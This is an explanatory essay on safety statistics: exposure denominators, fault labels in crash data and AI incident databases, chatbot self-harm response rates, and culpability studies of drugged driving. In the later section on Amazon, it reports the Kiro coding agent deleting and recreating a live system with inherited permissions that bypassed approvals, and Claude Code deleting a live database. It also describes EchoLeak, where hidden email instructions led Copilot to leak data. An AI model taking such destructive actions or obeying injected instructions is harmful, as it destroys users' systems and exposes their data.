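| Incidents per 1,000 conversations | 1 | 5 |
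| Incidents per 1,000 actions | 1 | 0.1 |

The coding agent is five times as dangerous per conversation but a tenth as dangerous per action. The rate per conversation helps someone decide whether to start another session with the agent. The rate per action helps an engineer estimate the risk of longer sessions, provided later actions are as safe as earlier ones.

Neither rate shows which system handles danger better. Suppose the incidents are all losses of data, which only actions that change or delete files can cause. Suppose also that the office assistant took 5,000 such actions and the coding agent only 1,000, because the agent spends most of its time reading files and running tests. The rates are then 2 and 10 incidents per 1,000 risky actions, so the coding agent's rate is again five times as high. Its harmless steps lowered its rate per action in the same way that freeway miles lower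 a driver's rate per mile. A fair comparison would also have to adjust for the mix of tasks.

Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen's warning applies here too. An agent that takes ten unnecessary steps for every useful one will have a low incident rate per action. If it deletes files unnecessarily, even the rate per risky action will make it look safer than it is, because the count includes risks the agent created itself. Neither habit lowers the rate per completed task.

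Mengesha and colleagues could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not report their failed attempts. They did classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud, but only by using a broad population at risk as the denominator. They call this "a rather weak denominator" because the number of people fraudsters targeted would be more informative.

### Chatbots and self-harm

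Mengesha and colleagues estimate a falling rate of poor chatbot responses about self-harm. Their work is a detailed attempt to count situations in which a harm is possible. Their method starts with a question that has four parts: the subject (here, conversations between US users and chatbots), the opportunity for harm (the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm), the risk event (a poor response) and the timeframe (a calendar year).

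The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately, using direct measurements where they exist, combinations of partial sources where they do not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the method requires the analyst to abstain. The two trends together lead to a verdict:

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
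| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

No direct measurement existed for self-harm conversations, so the researchers combined partial sources. The most important was OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) calculates that this is over a million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

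Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of weekly US chatbot users from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. Their estimate was about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied the 0.15% to every week and every company, which gave totals of 4 million relevant conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

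To measure harm, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied these shares by the number of monthly conversations to get their figures of 2.4 million and 4 million poor responses. Exposure had grown faster than harm, so they chose the category "mitigating", which received 58.6% of the weight in their uncertainty analysis.

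### Testing the falling rate

The researchers estimated exposure from OpenAI's weekly count of people, treating each person in each week as one conversation. The 12 million could be 12 million people who each raised the subject in a single week, or about 230,000 people who raised it every week of the year. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives. If it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false positives would make up two thirds of the 0.15%.

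These errors hardly affect the trend in the rate, because of how the researchers calculated harm. Let f be the share of poor responses:

**H = E × f, so H / E = f**

Dividing harm by exposure gives back f, the share used to calculate the harm. For 2024, f is assumed to be 60%. For 2025, it is an average of seven months at 60%, two at 20% and three at 8%. Weighting the months equally would give 40%, but the average is 33% because more people were using chatbots by the end of the year, so the later months count for more. If f had stayed at 60%, the same method would have given 7.2 million poor responses in 2025 and no change in the rate.

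OpenAI chose the test conversations behind f because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also defined failure more broadly than the question requires, counting any response that did not fully meet its standards, even if the response discouraged suicide.

The size of the improvement varies with the test. Poor responses fell by 87% between the older model, GPT-4o, and the October version of GPT-5, as calculated from the researchers' shares. When clinicians compared the two models on 630 difficult responses about suicide and self-harm, they found a fall of 52%. Across OpenAI's mental-health tests, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

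OpenAI reports one result from actual use. It estimates that the rate of responses that fell short in conversations about self-harm and suicide dropped by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. OpenAI did not publish the rate before or after the drop, so this figure cannot replace the 60% or the 8%, but it gives a rough check on the trend.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update went live on 3 October. Suppose the failure rate was constant until then and was 65% lower for the rest of the year. If user numbers grew steadily during 2025, about 36% of the year's relevant conversations took place in those last three months. The rate for the whole year would be about 23% lower than in 2024, compared with 44% lower in the case study. If only ChatGPT improved, and it accounted for 60% of use, the fall would be about 14%. Any improvement from the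 first version of GPT-5, released in August, would make these falls larger.

The stated probabilities do not fully reflect this weakness. The researchers allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and their simulation drew the four numbers independently. But they had calculated harm from exposure, so an error in user numbers would affect both and mostly cancel. Independent draws can also produce impossible results, such as 4.8 million poor responses in 4 million conversations if the 2024 harm estimate is doubled.

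ChatGPT's own failure rate probably fell in late 2025, given the improvement OpenAI saw in use. How far the rate fell across all US chatbots is unknown. To find out, companies would need to draw random samples of real conversations about self-harm from both years and have clinicians grade them all by the same standard.

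## How fault labels are made and what they hide

Most crash and incident records also contain a fault label, and the people who assign it have their own purposes and rules.

### Who decides, and by what rules

Police officers who attend a crash rely mostly on visible damage and what drivers and witnesses tell them. They may charge someone who broke a traffic law. Insurers need to know who pays, and they often start from presumptions, such as that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision. Civil courts ask whether each party took reasonable care. In most US states a court can divide the blame, so a driver who was 30% at fault recovers 70% of the loss, but a few states give nothing to a driver who was even slightly at fault.

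Researchers write their own rules for assigning fault. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read company reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether the automated vehicle was the "primary contributor". They kept a label if two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision. Some researchers hide the factor they are testing, such as alcohol, from the people who score responsibility.

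These groups can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a driver brakes hard at a traffic light with a very short yellow phase, and a speeding driver runs into her. The police charge the second driver with speeding, and his insurer pays for everything. A court might put 20% of the blame on the first driver, while a road engineer would lengthen the yellow phase.

Labels also depend on who wrote the account. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. Each report contains a written narrative and separate data fields, including where the vehicles made contact. Jang used a language model to classify, from the narratives, which vehicle struck the other. The model's answers matched the contact data in 87% of 1,604 crashes, but in only seven of 26 crashes where the contact data showed the automated vehicle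 striking the other.

Jang attributes this to the narratives, which operators write, and says the model's labels reflected their framing even though it was instructed to use only the contact geometry. The high overall agreement is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because automated vehicles were the striking party in only 10.7% of the crashes in that comparison. A model that never labelled them the striking party would have been right about 89% of the time.

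### The 94% figure

The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a summary of a national survey. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes. They recorded how each vehicle had been moving, the critical event that led to the first impact, the immediate reason for that event, and any other factors that might have made a crash more likely.

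The immediate reason is called the "critical reason", and it is often the last failure in a chain. Investigators normally chose one per crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%. It was unknown in the other 2%. According to the summary, the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as an assignment of fault.

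This rule tends to select the driver, because a driver is nearly always the last link in the causal chain. A junction's bad design comes years before someone misjudges a gap there. Road design was the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of 2.19 million crashes, or about one in 2,000. Investigators also inspected vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could spot a worn tyre but would miss many internal faults. The 94% figure doesn't count the other contributing factors they recorded.

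An earlier US study had produced a similar number with a looser definition. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors, the 1979 *Tri-level Study* found that driver error "contributes to" 92.6% of accidents. Under that wording, the road and the vehicle can also contribute to the same accidents.

Officials repeated NHTSA's result without its caveat. TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that state agencies and the US Department of Transportation said 94% of serious crashes were "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA's website also used the phrase. The original summary did not limit the figure to serious crashes.

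A Maine resident also cited the figure to the state legislature, along with the 2% for vehicles, while arguing that no data show vehicle inspections make roads safer. The survey behind these figures is poor evidence for that claim because it barely inspected the vehicles, and the 2% might be low partly because some states require inspections.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, called the claim misleading and dangerous. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Homendy told the site that road users do bear responsibility for their decisions, but she objected that the number lets planners, vehicle designers and regulators "off the hook".

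The 94% figure cannot show how many crashes automation would prevent either, because an automated driver removes human errors but makes its own. A crash can also have several causes. Out of 100 crashes, for example, more careful driving might have prevented 90, better junctions 50 and automatic braking 40. These numbers add up to 180 because many of the crashes could have been prevented in more than one way.

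The NTSB looks for those other remedies. Homendy (2026) recalled in a speech that the board attributed the 2014 breakup of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spacecraft, to the builder's failure to protect against a single human error becoming catastrophic. In an earlier speech, Homendy (2022) described how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its operator was watching a show on her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and had not programmed the car to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing. Homendy said that Uber, left to itself, might have blamed the death on human error and not investigated.

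### Crashes in which the other driver is to blame

The driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end collision, so a count of crashes in which the automated car was at fault omits most cases in which another driver hits it from behind. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) compares crash and mileage reports that companies filed in California between 2014 and 2020 with a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans driving their own cars. Other drivers hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human-driven cars.

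Part of this gap reflects where the companies tested. The human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial districts and 6.6 in dense urban areas. Waymo tested mostly along suburban commercial streets and had a rate of 10.4, close enough to the human rate there that chance could explain the difference. Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco. Goodall could not rule out that the city is simply busier than the urban areas in the human data.

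Most of the remaining excess came from crashes in which the automated car was standing still:

| Rear-end hits per million miles | Car moving | Car stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial districts | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The urban sample had only about five crashes. Goodall concludes that if the automated cars' behaviour played a part, the problem is more likely to be when and where they stopped than how sharply they braked. However, these rates are per mile, so a car that stops five times as often over the same distance would have five times as many of these crashes even if each stop were no riskier.

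Fault labels hide this pattern because, in each report, another driver hit a stationary car. Only the collision rate shows that this happened unusually often.

Newer data on Waymo's driverless cars show the opposite. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars' crashes that were serious enough to report to the police with those of human drivers in the same areas and years, up to 2024. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. Goodall counted even trivial contacts and mostly studied cars with a test driver aboard, so the two studies do not establish a trend. The newer data suggest that automated cars need not have a high rate of rear-end crashes.

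Safety claims that give only the share of crashes in which a system was at fault can be badly misleading. Suppose three systems each drive one million miles:

| | At-fault crashes | Not-at-fault crashes | All crashes | At-fault share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| System B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| System C | 10 | 2 | 12 | 83% |

All three have the same at-fault rate per mile. B has the lowest at-fault share, even though it crashes two and a half times as often as A. C looks worst because its at-fault share is the highest, but it has the fewest crashes because it is good at avoiding those that other people's mistakes would cause.

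Whether B is responsible for its 30 extra crashes depends on where and when it drives. If A and B use the same streets at the same hours, other drivers' mistakes should threaten both about equally, so B is probably provoking crashes or failing to avoid them. If B drives in a busier city, the traffic could account for all 30. The same uncertainty affects methods that use not-at-fault drivers to measure exposure.

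### "Human" or "AI" as the cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies entries from the AI Incident Database by cause. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying scheme. It has three fields for cause, which record which entity caused the harm (human, AI or other), whether that entity intended it, and whether the harm arose before or after deployment.

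According to the tracker, the share of incidents attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021, as has the share caused intentionally. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen each year. A reader could conclude that AI systems are becoming more reliable and that people are now the main problem.

But the kinds of incident in the database have also changed. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud has grown since 2022. When a criminal clones someone's voice to steal money, "human" is the natural label. More such scams, or more reporting of them, would raise the share of incidents labelled "human" even if every other AI system stayed as reliable as before.

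The share of incidents attributed to AI can also fall while their number rises. If a database gains 60 incidents attributed to AI and 40 attributed to humans in one year, then 90 and 210 in a later year, the AI share falls from 60% to 30% while the number of AI-attributed incidents grows by half.

The field also reduces a chain of events to a single entry, a weakness it shares with the 94% figure. Li and colleagues avoided this by allowing several "failure modes" per incident. They coded 499 generative AI incidents and found problems with how people used the system in 301 of them. When lawyers submitted court filings containing AI-generated falsehoods, the researchers recorded both "hallucination" and "improper use", because the harm occurred only if the system invented something and the user didn't check it.

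Most incidents still received only one code. The researchers applied their codes 557 times, or about 1.1 per incident. They recorded malicious use 198 times and a failure of safety guardrails only 13 times. News reports often describe what a scammer did but rarely which safeguards the developer built, so a coder who relies on them will find more human causes. Coders were also instructed to identify the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", which favours the last cause in the sequence, as NHTSA's rule did.

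### Who answers for AI incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what companies and others did after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from those responsible. About 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

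Many of the others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, and these companies often blamed the user or a third party. For example, after a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

Incidents were no more likely to get a response when a company was clearly identifiable. One organisation both built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The developer or deployer was unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a tagged response, mainly because victims, parents and legislators reacted to deepfakes. The database is not a representative sample and the groups are small, so these percentages may not hold for AI incidents in general. Still, they give no reason to treat a company's acceptance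 or denial of blame as evidence about what caused an incident.

### Two disputes at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a system in mid-December. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

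Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual action, and that the event had affected one cost-management service in one of 39 regions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident.

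Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) gives details that help reconcile the two accounts. Kiro typically needs approval from two people before it deploys changes, but in this case it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error made its access broader than intended.

If those details are right, each side has identified a necessary cause of the outage. Narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and so would a more cautious plan, even with the same permissions. Amazon's remark about "any developer tool" shows only that a person could have caused the same outage. To show that the AI made no difference, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents with the same access delete live systems.

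Amazon also added safeguards to its own procedures, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. The lack of such review contributed to the outage, but the label "user error" omits this cause.

A second dispute followed in March, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the contributing factors listed in an internal briefing note included new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

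Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, with a cause "unrelated to AI". But in the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have. An incident database could reasonably file this incident under human error, AI error or poor documentation.

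Users sometimes blame themselves too. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted engineer Alexey Grigorev's live database after a setup mistake on his new laptop. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. His account is candid and useful, but a record containing only "user error" would lose the details that another user or the developer could act on.

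### What fault labels are good for

Someone has to pay for the damage after a crash, and victims cannot wait for a full explanation of its causes. Fault rules settle claims and give people a reason to take care. A driver who expects to pay for a rear-end collision is more likely to keep a safe distance.

Fault also matters for repair, meaning an apology, compensation or a promise to change. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they studied harmed people who had not used the AI system. These people have little influence over developers unless a court or regulator can hold someone responsible. A long list of contributing factors could make that harder, because each party could point to the factors that others were responsible for.

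A database can record both who is liable for a collision and what contributed to it. A driver who hits a stationary automated car from behind may owe compensation, but the car's developer still needs to know that its cars stop where other drivers do not expect it. An analyst should not treat the driver's liability as evidence that the car's stopping played no part in the collision.

### Recording several contributing factors

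Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose an alternative to a single cause. They draw on methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from organisational decisions down to an individual's mistake. Their framework has three types of factor:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the standing instructions given to the model, and the software that connects it to tools.
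- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, excessive permissions or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice information, interpret it, choose an action or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

The researchers apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The table gives their analysis, and beside it the same scheme applied to the reported facts of the Kiro outage:

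| | EchoLeak | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's software did not filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output | Kiro could inherit its operator's permissions and so bypass the usual approvals |
| Contextual | An attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | A configuration error gave broad access, and peer review was not mandatory |
| Cognitive | Copilot did not distinguish hidden commands from the user's requests, or did so and followed them anyway | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment |

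Each row suggests a different fix, often by a different team. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap somewhat. Company policies such as peer review fit awkwardly under "contextual", whereas the aviation scheme they cite has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences.

The larger obstacle is a lack of evidence. The two explanations in EchoLeak's last row call for different repairs, and investigators cannot tell from public information which is right. They would need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and a history of changes to the system. The written reasoning may still not match the process that produced the action. Public databases rarely contain any of these records, so their editors can often only list plausible factors.

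Factor counts can also mislead. Investigators find only what they look for, and the survey behind the 94% figure found few internal vehicle faults because its investigators weren't looking for them. A factor that appears in most incidents may be just as common when nothing goes wrong. If 80% of incidents with coding agents involve broad permissions, those permissions may be dangerous, or 80% of all sessions may have them.

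## Culpability analysis

Researchers can directly measure how common a drug is among ordinary drivers by stopping passing drivers and asking for a blood or saliva sample. Some drivers refuse, and those who have taken a drug are probably the most likely to refuse. The drug then looks rarer in ordinary traffic than it is, which raises its apparent risk.

Culpability analysis, also called responsibility analysis, compares drivers who were responsible for their crashes with drivers who crashed but were not responsible, so it needs no roadside survey. A driver who is hit while waiting at a red light is there more or less by chance, so a group of such drivers should resemble the traffic around them. If a drug makes people crash, it should be more common among the responsible drivers.

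### Scoring responsibility

Most of these studies use a scale that Robertson and Drummer published in 1994, or a version of it. The scale lists eight factors that might excuse a driver: the condition of the road, the condition of the vehicle, the driving conditions, the type of crash, what witnesses saw, whether the driver obeyed the law, the difficulty of the manoeuvre, and fatigue. More excuses give a higher score. *The involvement of drugs in drivers of motor vehicles* (Drummer, Gerostamoulos and colleagues, 2004) classed drivers who scored below 13 as culpable, those above 15 as not culpable, and the rest as "contributory".

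*Syncope and subsequent traffic crash*, a study of drivers who had fainted before, uses a version with seven factors taken from police reports. Totals run from 7 to 35, and the cut-offs are almost the same. A driver who runs a red light on a dry road in daylight might score 1 on every factor, for a total of 7. The driver he hits might score 5 for obeying the law, 5 for the other driver's contribution, 3 for the type of collision and 1 on each of the other four factors. Her total of 17 classifies her as non-responsible, though the score has no legal meaning.

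The people who score responsibility must not know who had taken the drug. Drummer's team added the blood results to each file only after scoring it. When researchers measure the factor by interview, the interviewers must also not know which drivers were responsible, as was the case in *The distracted mind on the wheel*, a French study of mind wandering.

Scorers must also judge what a driver did and ignore why. *Cannabis, alcohol and fatal road accidents* (Martin, Gadegbeku and colleagues, 2017) counts running a light or braking too late as grounds for responsibility, but not drunkenness, inexperience or using a phone. If drunkenness itself counted, the study would find that alcohol causes crashes whatever the data contained. The fatigue item on the original scale doesn't fit this rule well, because a drug can make a driver tired.

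Researchers then have to decide what to do with the ambiguous drivers. Drummer's team dropped them. The mind-wandering study counted them as responsible, and so did Martin's team, on the grounds that removing any one necessary error would have prevented the crash. The choice can change the result. In a study of injured drivers in British Columbia, 21% were ambiguous. Its published counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.7 for drivers with at least 2 ng/ml of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, when the ambiguous drivers are left out. The ratio is 1.4 if they all count as responsible and 1.9 if none do.

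### Why exposure cancels

Let c be the rate of responsible crashes per kilometre and n the rate of non-responsible crashes. E is the distance driven, as before. The subscript 1 marks drivers with the factor and 0 marks drivers without it. The expected numbers of crashed drivers are:

| | Responsible | Non-responsible |
|---|---|---|
| With the factor | E₁ × c₁ | E₁ × n₁ |
| Without the factor | E₀ × c₀ | E₀ × n₀ |

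Dividing along each row removes the distance, because it appears in both cells:

**OR = (E₁c₁ / E₁n₁) ÷ (E₀c₀ / E₀n₀) = (c₁ / n₁) / (c₀ / n₀)**

Suppose sober drivers cover 100 million km and have 6 responsible and 4 non-responsible crashes per million km, or 600 and 400 in total. Drivers who have taken a drug cover 5 million km at rates of 12 and 4, so they have 60 responsible and 20 non-responsible crashes. The odds ratio is (60 / 20) ÷ (600 / 400), or 2. If the drug group had driven twice as far, it would have had 120 and 40 crashes, and the odds ratio would still be 2.

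The recording probability q can cancel too. If the police hear about only half of the drug users' crashes, both cells in the top row halve and the odds ratio stays the same. The probability cancels only if the police miss responsible and non-responsible crashes equally often within each group, or if any difference between the two kinds of crash is the same for both groups.

The odds ratio equals c₁ / c₀, the relative risk of a responsible crash, only if n₁ = n₀, meaning that the drug does not change how often other people's mistakes lead to a crash.

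### From responsible crashes to all crashes

Even when n₁ = n₀, the odds ratio from such a study differs from the increase in a driver's total risk of crashing, though readers often treat them as the same. In the example, the drug users have 16 crashes per million km and the sober drivers have 10, so the drug users' total risk is 1.6 times as high. This is less than the odds ratio of 2 because the drug has no effect on the crashes that other people cause.

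Rogeberg and Elvik, in *The effects of cannabis intoxication on motor vehicle collision revisited and revised*, gave a simple correction. Let p be the responsible share of crashes among drivers without the factor, c₀ / (c₀ + n₀). Then:

**total relative risk = p × OR + (1 − p)**

The formula comes from dividing one group's total rate, c₁ + n, by the other's, c₀ + n, and replacing c₁ with OR × c₀. With an odds ratio of 2 and p = 0.6, it gives 1.6. In the culpability studies that Rogeberg and Elvik re-examined, p ranged from 42% to 76%, so an odds ratio of 2 could mean a total relative risk from 1.42 to 1.76.

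In *A meta-analysis of the crash risk of cannabis-positive drivers in culpability studies*, Røgeberg (2019) built a statistical model that estimates both risks together. Across 13 studies, cannabis multiplied the risk of a culpable crash by 1.42 (1.11–1.75) and the risk of any crash by 1.28 (1.16–1.40). The ranges in brackets, here and below, are 95% intervals, which show roughly how much uncertainty in an estimate comes from chance alone.

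These figures are much lower than earlier ones. Two reviews from 2012 gave odds ratios for cannabis of 1.92 and 2.66. When Rogeberg and Elvik reworked the reviews, these fell to about 1.3 and 1.6. In 2016 they reported 1.36 (1.15–1.61) from their own, larger collection of studies.

The correction for culpability explains only part of that fall and none of the change in the second review, which contained no culpability studies. Both reviews had used raw counts that did not account for many cannabis users being young. A misread table in the first review also turned an odds ratio of 2.6 into 7.2. For another study, the first review counted partly culpable drivers as culpable, and leaving them out reduced the odds ratio from 4.4 to 1.7.

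The uncorrected odds ratio is still useful for measuring how much a drug impairs driving. That requires c₁ / c₀, which could be the same in two countries with different traffic. The total relative risk depends on p, so it would be lower where other people's mistakes cause more of the crashes.

The correction also relies on n₁ = n₀. The table below keeps the sober drivers' rates at 6 and 4 and changes what the drug does:

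| Effect of the drug | c₁ | n₁ | Odds ratio | Corrected estimate | True total relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users make more mistakes | 12 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Users make more mistakes and are worse at avoiding other people's | 12 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Users make as many mistakes but avoid half of other people's | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the drug is more dangerous than in the first, yet its odds ratio is lower. In the third, users are safer than sober drivers, yet the odds ratio is 2. The third case is conceivable for cannabis, because in experiments some users notice that they are impaired and drive more cautiously. A culpability study alone cannot distinguish the first row from the third.

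### What the drug studies found

Drummer and his colleagues studied 3,398 drivers who died in three Australian states between 1990 and 1999. Of the 1,704 with no alcohol or drugs in their blood, 1,214 were culpable and 376 were not, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. The ratio was higher for drivers with THC, but the estimate depends on very few people. The critical review *Cannabis and road crashes* (White, 2017) lists 51 culpable and five non-culpable drivers who had taken only cannabis, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 3.2. If the scorers had judged three of the 51 non-culpable, the odds ratio would have been 1.9.

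The largest study, Laumon, Gadegbeku and colleagues' *Cannabis intoxication and fatal road crashes in France*, compared 6,766 drivers responsible for fatal crashes between 2001 and 2003 with 3,006 who were not. Of the responsible drivers, 8.8% had at least 1 ng/ml of THC, compared with 2.8% of the others. Many of the drivers with THC were young, and 42% were also over the alcohol limit. For any detectable amount of THC, the raw odds ratio was 3.17. It fell to 2.37 after adjustment for alcohol, and to 1.78 after also adjusting for age, type of vehicle and time of day. Martin's team repeated the work on 4,059 drivers in fatal crashes from 2011, with experts judging responsibility.

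*The culpability of drivers killed in New Zealand road crashes* (Poulsen, Moar and Pirie, 2014) used blood results from 1,046 drivers who died over five years. Between 2010 and 2016, the British Columbia team collected blood left over from the treatment of 3,005 injured drivers who survived, found police reports for 2,318 of them, and scored responsibility by computer.

| Study | Odds ratio for alcohol | Odds ratio for cannabis |
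|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1990–1999 | 3.7 (1.5–9.1) at 0.10–0.15% | 2.7 (1.02–7.0) |
| France, 2001–2003 | 8.5 (7.2–10.1) for any amount | 1.78 (1.40–2.25) |
| France, 2011 | 17.8 (12.1–26.1) above the legal limit | 1.65 (1.16–2.34) |
| New Zealand | 13.7 (4.3–44) | 1.3 (0.8–2.3) |
| British Columbia, 2010–2016 | 6.0 (3.9–9.8) at 0.08% or more | 1.74 (0.59–6.36) at 5 ng/ml or more |

The alcohol column is a check on the method. Roadside studies have shown since the 1960s that alcohol raises the risk of crashing, so a sound culpability study should find the same effect, and all five did. In the first French study the odds ratio also rose with blood alcohol, from 2.7 for drivers below 0.5 grams per litre to 39.6 for those at 2 grams or more.

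Even for alcohol, the corrected risks are smaller than the odds ratios. In British Columbia, 60% of the drivers without alcohol were responsible, so an odds ratio of 6 corresponds to a total risk about four times theirs.

Passing this check does not prove that the method can measure a small effect. Most of the errors described below would inflate the results for alcohol as well as cannabis, so a study with these errors would pass easily. A stricter test would add a factor that cannot affect driving, for which the odds ratio should be close to 1.

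For cannabis, the results are inconsistent even on how risk changes with dose. The Australian odds ratio rose to 6.6 (1.5–28.0) at 5 ng/ml or more. In New Zealand it was 1.0 (0.4–2.4) above that level and 3.1 (0.9–10) below 2 ng/ml, the reverse of what we would expect if cannabis were the cause. The British Columbia estimates rose with dose, but the highest group had only 20 drivers with a clear responsibility score, fewer than the 51 the team had calculated it needed for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.5. A modest increase in risk fits most of these results, and the data cannot rule out a very small one.

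### How the method fails

Scorers can sometimes guess the drug result. White points out that a police report may mention a smell of alcohol, and that even "the car was weaving" is a strong hint. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 60 of 100 users are responsible, the same share as among other drivers. If hints lead the scorers to move ten of the other 40 users into the responsible group, the odds ratio rises from 1 to 1.56.

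Computer scoring removes the scorer's guesses but not those of the police officer who wrote the report. Laumon and colleagues checked their scale against experts who judged 2,683 of the drivers without considering alcohol or drugs. Agreement was good (kappa 0.71). The experts' judgements gave a raw odds ratio for cannabis of 2.87, compared with 3.32 from the scale.

Honest mistakes usually have the opposite effect. If scorers misclassify 10% of drivers regardless of drug use, a true odds ratio of 2 appears as about 1.7 when p is 0.6.

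A factor can also bias a record of fatal crashes by changing who dies, because drivers enter the record only if someone is killed. Laumon's team found that, among drivers who were not at fault, cannabis users were more likely to die than other drivers, perhaps partly because of motorcycles, older cars and unworn seat belts. These extra deaths made cannabis look too common among drivers not at fault, so the team removed 976 not-at-fault drivers who were the only people killed in their crashes.

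White objects that removing these drivers inflates the odds ratio. He has a point, because the researchers kept responsible drivers who were the only person killed, and if cannabis users are more vulnerable in a crash, that group would include more of them too. But 2.7% of the remaining non-responsible drivers were over the alcohol limit, close to the roughly 2.5% estimated by other methods for French drivers in general. This supports the researchers' choice for alcohol, though they had no such outside figure for cannabis.

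Selective testing may be a larger problem in the French data. Of the 20,401 drivers in fatal crashes, 47% lacked a full set of drug and alcohol results. The odds ratio is biased if the police are more likely to test drivers who seem both responsible for the crash and drugged. Testing all responsible drivers more often would not bias it, since that would affect users and non-users equally. Suppose 5% of 1,000 responsible drivers and 5% of 1,000 others have taken a drug that has no effect. If the police test 90% of the responsible users and half of everyone else, the odds ratio is 1.8.

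Laumon's team estimated the rate of cannabis use among untested responsible drivers by adjusting the tested drivers' rate for differences in characteristics such as age. The two rates were almost the same, 8.8% for the tested drivers and 8.5% for the untested, but this comparison could not show whether the police had picked out people who looked drugged. The British Columbia design is stronger on this point because doctors had taken the blood for medical reasons, and a waiver of consent meant that no driver could refuse.

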